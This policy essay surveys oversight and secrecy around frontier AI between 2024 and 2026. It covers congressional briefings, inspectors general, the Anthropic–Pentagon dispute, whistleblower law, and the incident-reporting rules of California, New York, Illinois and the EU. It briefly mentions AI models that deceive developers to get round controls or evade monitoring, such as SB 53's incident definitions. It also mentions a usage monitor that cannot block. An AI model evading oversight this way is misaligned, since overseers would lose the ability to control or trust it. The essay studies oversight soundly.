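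A licensing system for releasing models would be easier to defend. It would resemble the approval of aircraft or medicines. Courts accept licences that affect speech if the rules are clear, decisions are quick and open to judicial review, and the government has to justify a refusal. If a court decided that the rules targeted the content of a model's output, the government would need to show that they served a compelling interest and were narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was near. They expect a court using similar reasoning to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of an AI system.

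Ordinary rulemaking can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. Approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days. By then, developers may have replaced the models the rule was about. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. That would be faster, but it would also remove the public's opportunity to comment on a secrecy rule before it takes effect. This opportunity is a basic protection under the Tshwane Principles, and it matters more when the later decisions will be secret.

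Even if courts upheld the law, it might prove unenforceable. Mark and Scher note that only nine countries and no terrorist groups are known to have nuclear weapons, and suggest that secrecy may be part of the reason. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably matters more, whereas an AI researcher can remember a new algorithm and try a small version on a home computer. Leaks are also difficult to contain and to punish. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret military documents on a chat site, and they spread around the world. Prosecutors often avoid leak trials for fear of exposing more secrets.

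An American statute could stop an American from publishing evidence that a widely used safety method fails, if an official decided that the evidence also showed how to defeat the method. It would not stop a laboratory in Paris or Beijing from making the same discovery, just as Szilard could not stop Joliot. Mark and Scher want classification to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors, but developers who rely on the failed method would need to know that it fails. A statute that copied the Atomic Energy Act would have to let engineers without security clearances receive such warnings, or they would go on using the method.

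## Congress, inspectors and employees: who can check classified AI work, 2024 to 2026

If a law let officials classify AI research, someone outside the agency would need to check how they used that power. The government's secret testing and use of AI models already need such a check. The public can't provide it, and judges see only the cases brought to them, so the job falls to members of Congress, to inspectors and auditors allowed into classified programmes, and to employees who report what they know.

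### What Congress hears

US law requires the president and the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including important plans and failures. The wording goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress informed in the same way. The commission already had that duty in 1947, when it told its staff to hide experiments on humans, so the duty alone gives limited protection. Today's intelligence committees meet in private, employ staff with clearances and can issue subpoenas.

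It is also unclear how much AI testing the duty covers. A National Security Agency test may well be an intelligence activity, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the nuclear agency that tested Claude belongs to the Energy Department. Other committees oversee most of their work. If three agencies test the same model, each committee may see one part of the results without knowing that the other parts exist.

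In extraordinary circumstances, the president can also limit reporting of a covert action to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. Since 2010, the law has required that the other committee members get at least a general description. The defense secretary has a similar power over some of the most closely held military programmes.

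After such a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He had little other recourse, so he kept a sealed copy of the letter.

A legislator hearing about an AI test would be in a worse position than Rockefeller, because the result's meaning depends on details that a briefer can leave out without lying. For example, an official might say that a model failed in all ten attempts to break into a power company's network. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests (0.75 to the tenth power). The legislator would need to ask how many attempts the testers made, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, what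 tools the model had, and whether a newer model had replaced it. Senators did question CAISI later in 2026, but they can't ask about a test they haven't heard of.

### Inspectors general and the GAO

Large departments have an inspector general, who can demand records, interview staff and report to both the department's head and Congress. Inspectors are the best-placed outsiders to check most secret programmes, because those with clearance can read the original test logs. But the defense secretary may stop an inspector's inquiry to protect national security, as long as Congress receives an explanation within 30 days. The president can also dismiss inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them.

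The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, usually at a committee's request or because a statute requires it. It can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with the GAO but generally refuse information for audits of their core work, such as collecting and analysing intelligence. The GAO can therefore audit CAISI much more easily than the NSA, even if both have tested the same model.

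Several of these offices have examined AI. Their public reports mostly concern management:

- In 2022 the GAO reported that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI work listed 685 projects. It covered only unclassified ones.
- In December 2024 the GAO found that none of the federal risk assessments of AI in critical infrastructure had combined the size of a possible harm with its probability.
- The same month, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were at an early stage of adopting AI for intelligence work. Staff could not always tell whether the software they bought contained it.
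- In January 2025 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that the department had an incomplete picture of its own uses of AI.

None of these reports assessed a secret test of a frontier model. They suggest that such an assessment would be difficult, because inspectors usually begin with a list of programmes, and the lists were incomplete even where nothing was secret.

The government may have no record of the most capable AI models. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals for the White House by Rosen and Covino, points out that developers often use their best models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. Testing of those models is "voluntary and uneven", and the government's agreements seem to cover only models that a company intends to release. The paper proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect information on AI risks centrally,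 and that the government recruit a reserve of outside experts who already hold clearances. These experts would help inspectors and congressional committees at least as much as they would help the agencies, although the proposal gives inspectors and committees no role. Central collection would also give Congress a single office to question, if Congress insisted on access to the information.

### Commercial models on classified networks

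When the government buys an AI model and runs it on its own secret network, the developer, which knows the model best, can no longer monitor how the government uses it.

The best public account of such an arrangement comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

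A facility clearance lets a company take on classified work, but each employee who sees that work must also have a personal clearance and a need to know the particular information. An engineer who learned on a secret project that a unit was misusing Claude could not lawfully tell a chief executive who lacked either one.

Anthropic would be unlikely to learn of the misuse by watching the model, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov gives them. The monitor that produces the scores can't block anything. Anthropic also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving it for use. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. Its usage policy for the military is therefore "a purely contractual limit" that it has no technical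 means to enforce.

Someone with access to the network could still check whether users follow the policy. Suppose an inspector general drew 300 sessions at random and found no breaches. If more than 1% of all sessions had broken the rules, the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 5%. The inspector could publish this result without revealing any operation. But in a million sessions, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 breaches, so the inspector should also examine the sessions with the highest risk scores. Both methods would still miss some breaches, because a request to match two lists of names may look the same whether the lists describe foreign agents or American protesters.

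A developer can also train a model to refuse certain work. This works on a secret network as it does anywhere else, without anyone having to observe the model. But the model may also refuse something in the middle of a customer's lawful operation.

### What the Anthropic dispute showed

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

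Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memo that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said Anthropic had offered exceptions only if officers called the company in real time to ask. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the department feared people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

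On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within days Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had no basis to suspect sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on the second statute, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, who also wrote the Khashoggi opinion, held that this law does not require a hostile motive. Judge Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of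 Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that opposes the ruling, quotes her view that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception.

The two rulings can both stand because the statutes are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction remains in place, while the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts under the second law. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

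The evidence on access favoured Anthropic. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, but that is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court also relied on refusals at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control, which Judge Lin noted had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

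The Pentagon's concern was still serious, because a commander can't test every situation in advance or tell from a supplier's promise not to interfere what the model will refuse. But if a court may treat trained refusals as a security risk, developers have a reason to remove the only limits that work without the customer's help. Only government inspectors and Congress could then check the remaining limits.

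A developer that asks how its model is used may also be penalized for asking, which will presumably lead other suppliers to ask fewer questions. Michael cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still counted the question towards the company's "risk level".

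Congress also received little information. The first statute required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not be enough. He sent six identical letters that left this out. Secrecy did not justify the omission, since the government later filed its whole record in open court. A member of Congress could have noticed the omission only by comparing the letter with the statute. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such a law could help, but only with incidents that suppliers are able to see.

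### An official who learns of a danger

Inspectors and legislators who don't know what to ask depend on insiders to tell them. An official with a clearance can do this lawfully in several ways, and the right one depends on the official's employer.

Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, they may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely.

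An urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. If an analyst thought an agency should warn hospitals about an AI model's hacking abilities, the agency could answer that it had weighed the warning against the loss of a source, and that the analyst just disagreed. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress later gave inspectors general more say over what counts as urgent.

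CAISI employees come under federal personnel law instead, which protects most civil servants who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That wording fits an alarming AI test much better. They may take classified evidence of such a danger to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. They may also take it to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. So an employee's protection for telling a senator about a CAISI test could depend on whether the Commerce Department or the NSA classified the result.

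Employees who tell the public about classified AI work can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act forbids anyone to give information about national defense to a person not entitled to receive it, if the discloser has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. The act has no public-interest defence, and judges generally exclude evidence of a good motive. At Daniel Ellsberg's trial over the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied them. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one report about Russian attempts to hack American election officials, some of whom the leak might have warned.

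Officials also sign agreements that outlast their employment. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court took away a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without the agency's review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

British law is similar but has lighter penalties. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing any information about their work without authority, whether or not it does harm. Other civil servants, who would include UK AISI staff, commit one if they make a damaging disclosure about certain subjects, such as defence, or disclose information likely to help somebody commit a crime. Disclosing a working method for a cyberattack would probably be an offence, while saying in general terms that a model had failed a test might not be. The maximum sentence is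 two years.

The British act has no public-interest defence either. In the 2002 case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was compatible with free speech. It reasoned that he could have taken his concerns to senior officials, or asked for permission to publish and gone to court if permission was refused. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended adding a public-interest defence and creating an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns. The Tshwane Principles also call for such a defence. Parliament passed a new National Security Act in 2023 without adding one.

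Supporters of a public-interest defence argue that the lawful routes for reporting a danger lead back to the people who hid it, and that a jury can judge whether a disclosure was a warning or a betrayal. Opponents reply that a single official rarely knows what else a disclosure would reveal. They could also cite the unilateralist's curse. If 1,000 people know a secret that ought to stay secret, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that somebody does is 63%. The objection is strong against a defence for anyone who sincerely thought they were right to publish, but much weaker against one limited to people who first tried an inspector and a committee, then published the finding without the method.

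### Staff of private laboratories

Most employees of AI companies hold no official secrets. The main barriers to their speaking out are contracts and the prospect of losing their jobs.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

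The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. It also called for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If no adequate process existed, employees should be able to go public without punishment, while avoiding needless disclosure of trade secrets. This treats publication as a last resort, but leaves the employee to decide when the other routes have failed.

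The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would meet part of this demand. It would protect employees and contractors who report an AI security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to their employer, a regulator or Congress, and no employment contract could waive the protection. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Both chambers sent the bill to committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

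California acted first with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, which mostly covers what developers must publish and report but also protects some of their employees. A frontier developer may not forbid or punish reports by these employees to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports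 to directors every quarter.

SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. Other employees who find the same evidence have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does not cover contractors, who do much of the testing at some companies, or disclosures to journalists. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little to help an engineer worried about how the military uses her company's model.

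### One finding, two people

In a hypothetical case, an AI model already on sale gives beginners expert help in making a chemical weapon from an ingredient that 40 companies supply. Specialists judge that the instructions from 14 of 40 trial sessions would have worked. A CAISI official learns this from a classified test. A safety engineer at the model's Californian developer gets the same result on her own, and she has no clearance and no government contract.

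| Who might be told | The official | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Yes, if the manager has a clearance and needs to know | Yes, and SB 53 protects her |
| An inspector general | Yes, and the law protects him | Yes, as a federal authority under SB 53 |
| A committee of Congress | Yes, in a secure setting; his protection depends on which agency classified the finding | Yes, though SB 53 does not spell out whether Congress is a "federal authority" |
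| California's attorney general | Only with his agency's permission | Yes, and SB 53 protects her |
| The forty suppliers | Only in a version that his agency has cleared | Usually no crime, but the company could dismiss or sue her |
| A journalist | No; he could go to prison | The same risks as with the suppliers |

The engineer can phone a supplier of the ingredient and warn that an AI model can help people misuse it, so new customers should be checked carefully. If the official gives the same warning without permission, he may commit a crime, even though the warning contains no part of the method. He has better access to people who can order a response, but is less free than the engineer to warn suppliers. She would lose most of that freedom if she had found the result on a classified contract, or if it concerned the design of a nuclear weapon and so counted as Restricted Data.

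The official's most useful first step is probably to draft that one-sentence warning and ask his agency to clear it for release to the suppliers. If the agency refuses, he can take the draft and the refusal to the inspector general, who would then know what to ask.

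## Laws that require AI developers to disclose risks, 2024 to 2026

The safety engineer in that example may choose to warn the suppliers. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that bear on whether her employer must tell anyone. Her case is difficult for these laws because she has credible evidence of a danger but nobody has been harmed.

### What developers must report

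The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and imposes heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. All developers covered by the bill must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

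Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

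Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed, and the engineer's finding fits none of them. Her company would not have to publish the finding either, because the model is already on sale and developers must publish assessments only when they release a new or substantially modified model. The company would still have to follow its own framework, which might commit it to reporting the finding, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Otherwise it could probably stay silent until its next release.

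The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. As in California, an event generally counts as a serious incident only if it causes harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

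The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary and is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, and must update the report if they have reason to believe that their argument for accepting those risks no longer holds. The engineer's finding would almost certainly give her company such a reason, so in Europe it would have to tell the AI Office even though nobody had been hurt.

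New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the act and California's SB 53 have the same computing and revenue thresholds. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template. SB 315's main addition is an independent third-party audit, required from January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

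| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
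| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent |
| What the public sees | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed | Safety framework; a report with each new model | As in California | Safety framework, on California's template |
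| What developers may remove from public documents | Under the code, sensitive commercial details and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much as in California | On California's template |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

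Under the EU code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could postpone the report by investigating slowly. California's deadline is longer, at 15 days, but it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves less room for delay.

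The fines differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

while California's $1 million would be 0.005% of its revenue. California also fines only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has a duty to report incidents but faces no penalty under the act for ignoring it. A court case and the publicity around it would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

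All these laws use computing power to determine which models they cover, which lets developers calculate in advance whether a law applies. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, calls a computing threshold a screen rather than a definition of risk, because more efficient methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing. She adds that fine-tuning can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. California partly addresses the fine-tuning problem by counting the computing that a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later changes.

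### Who learns about an incident

Most information about incidents goes to officials and stays with them. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the act does not require them to do so or to warn people in danger. The fallout victims and uranium miners lost in federal court because officials had the same kind of choice.

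From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. If five companies filed three incident reports between them in a year, the summary might reveal little more than how many reports there were.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access. In *Senate Bill No. 53*, they explained that these reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, while even classified documents normally have a declassification date.

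Companies may also report more candidly if they expect their reports to stay confidential. American aviation has relied on confidentiality since 1976, when NASA began collecting reports of near misses from pilots. But NASA publishes accounts of individual events with the names removed, so other pilots can learn from them. AI regulators would find this harder, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account might identify the company. Once a fix exists, they could still publish it along with the type of failure.

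In Europe, an incident report could give a national authority duties that the AI Act does not mention. If the report described a real and immediate risk to life, the authority could no longer claim that it did not know, and under the judgment on the Istanbul rubbish tip, it would have to act and inform the people exposed. This argument would be much weaker for a diffuse risk with no identifiable victims.

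### Exceptions for secrecy

A developer that publishes a document under SB 53 can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes similar rules in New York. Requiring developers to explain redactions partly corrects a weakness of private secrecy, because readers can see that something is missing. But the company decides what to remove and doesn't need prior approval.

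California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company signed a contract that forbade it to reveal the results of a classified test, it could argue that it need not include them in a report to the state. It is uncertain how far a court would let an agency and a company exempt themselves from state law in this way, but the word "strictly" suggests that a vague promise of confidentiality would not be enough.

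The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a contractor. A general-purpose model sold to the public therefore remains covered if an army also uses it, but a special version sold only to a defence ministry would probably be exempt.

Article 78 of the act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect national security interests and any trade secrets, source code or classified information they receive. The code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, unless national security laws that apply to them, including foreign ones, require redactions. An American developer could therefore have to remove the results of a classified American test from its report, leaving European officials with a risk assessment that may lack its most important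 evidence.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has wider exceptions. Governments that join it promise to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights and democracy. But the convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

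A country has fair reasons for such exceptions, since it cannot publish the weaknesses of a targeting system while soldiers depend on it. But several of the exceptions, as drafted, exempt whole activities, including any harmless findings about those activities. They would be easier to defend if they covered only information that needs protection.

### Models that a company uses only internally

Most published reports cover models that a company is about to sell. A company may use a more capable model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

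The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this would cover a model that writes most of the code for the company's next product. The code of practice requires signatories to assess risks while developing a model they intend to sell, but the full model report is due only at release.

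SB 53 covers internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need may see these summaries. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty to send regular summaries to that state's emergency management agency. The public gets nothing comparable, because California requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others.

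Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now forecasts AI progress, argued in the April 2025 essay "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical" that such secrecy could be disastrous. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up its own research and create still stronger systems. Only a small team, the company's leaders and perhaps a few officials would know about it.

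He thinks this is unsafe because those few people would have to judge whether the systems were trustworthy without help from most of the world's experts on the problem. They would be in a hurry and could easily persuade one another that all was well. He thinks it is unethical because they would gain enormous power over everyone else without their knowledge or consent.

The main argument against publicity is that it would help rivals. An announcement that a method works lets them stop trying other methods, even if it gives no details. It could also prompt attempts to steal the model's weights. And if rivals caught up, the leading developer would have less time to make its system safe, which is why Bostrom worried about openness just before AI surpasses human abilities.

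Kokotajlo once found this argument persuasive but changed his mind. He now expects rivals to race as hard as they can whatever the leader announces, and China to find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that secrecy can keep a country's own legislators in the dark even when it fails to stop foreign spies. Publicity could still have done harm, since spying takes time and not every rival has good spies.

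In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a middle course in *TIME*. Developers would disclose important new capabilities when they discover them, the goals they train a model to pursue, and their reasons for believing it is safe. They could do this without publishing weights or algorithms. Rivals would still learn that a capability exists, so the idea hazard remains, but outsiders could examine the safety argument before the company relied on it.

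His safety argument seems stronger than his argument about rivals. A secret lead makes a system safer only if the leading developer spends the time on safety, and outsiders can't check whether it does. Outside experts also need access to the model, or at least to test results, because they can't find many mistakes in an argument by reading only a summary. California's confidential reports meet only a small part of this need. If the secret period lasted six months, the company might write two summaries for the state, and the act doesn't require the state to show them to an expert.

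### How much companies disclose

Before these laws took effect, developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University first published in 2023, measures how much they disclose. For the December 2025 edition, the team scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, including whether a company disclosed its training data, computing power, risk tests and how people used its model. Companies could submit information, and the team searched for it when they did not.

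The average score was about 40. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power and what happened after release.

The average fell 18 points from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the team had changed the indicators and added companies, including some of the most secretive. Meta was in both editions, and its score fell from 60 to 31. That drop is probably too large for the change of indicators to explain fully.

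The index is less informative about secret dangers. It gives a point for disclosing where training data came from just as it does for disclosing a risk test, and a company can score well by documenting a model that is not especially dangerous. The five developers closest to the frontier in the list, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, averaged 33:

(46 + 41 + 35 + 31 + 14) ÷ 5 ≈ 33

So the developers whose models were most likely to have dangerous abilities disclosed less than average. Some of the missing information was commercially valuable, and some could have helped attackers, but an index of what companies publish can't show which of these reasons led them to withhold it. The edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it serves as a baseline for judging the state laws but can't show whether they work.

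### Bills in Congress

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The pending bills, including the federal whistleblower bill that its sponsor tried to fast-track in September, will lapse in January.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists model cards, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, and presents its single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's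 development, release or internal use over "an imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, much of what California, New York and Illinois require could disappear. Companies complain that different rules in every state are costly, especially for small businesses. The complaint is weaker for incident reports than for most AI rules, because the three states borrowed from one another's laws and a company that prepares a report within 72 hours will easily meet California's deadline. The complaint would be stronger if more states wrote their own definitions.

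Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, has since revised it to let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a report that she would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Federal law would then require developers to disclose some of what Kokotajlo wants outsiders to know. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats won both chambers in November and she may go ahead without him.

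On 19 November three other members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states adopt stronger rules. One sponsor said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

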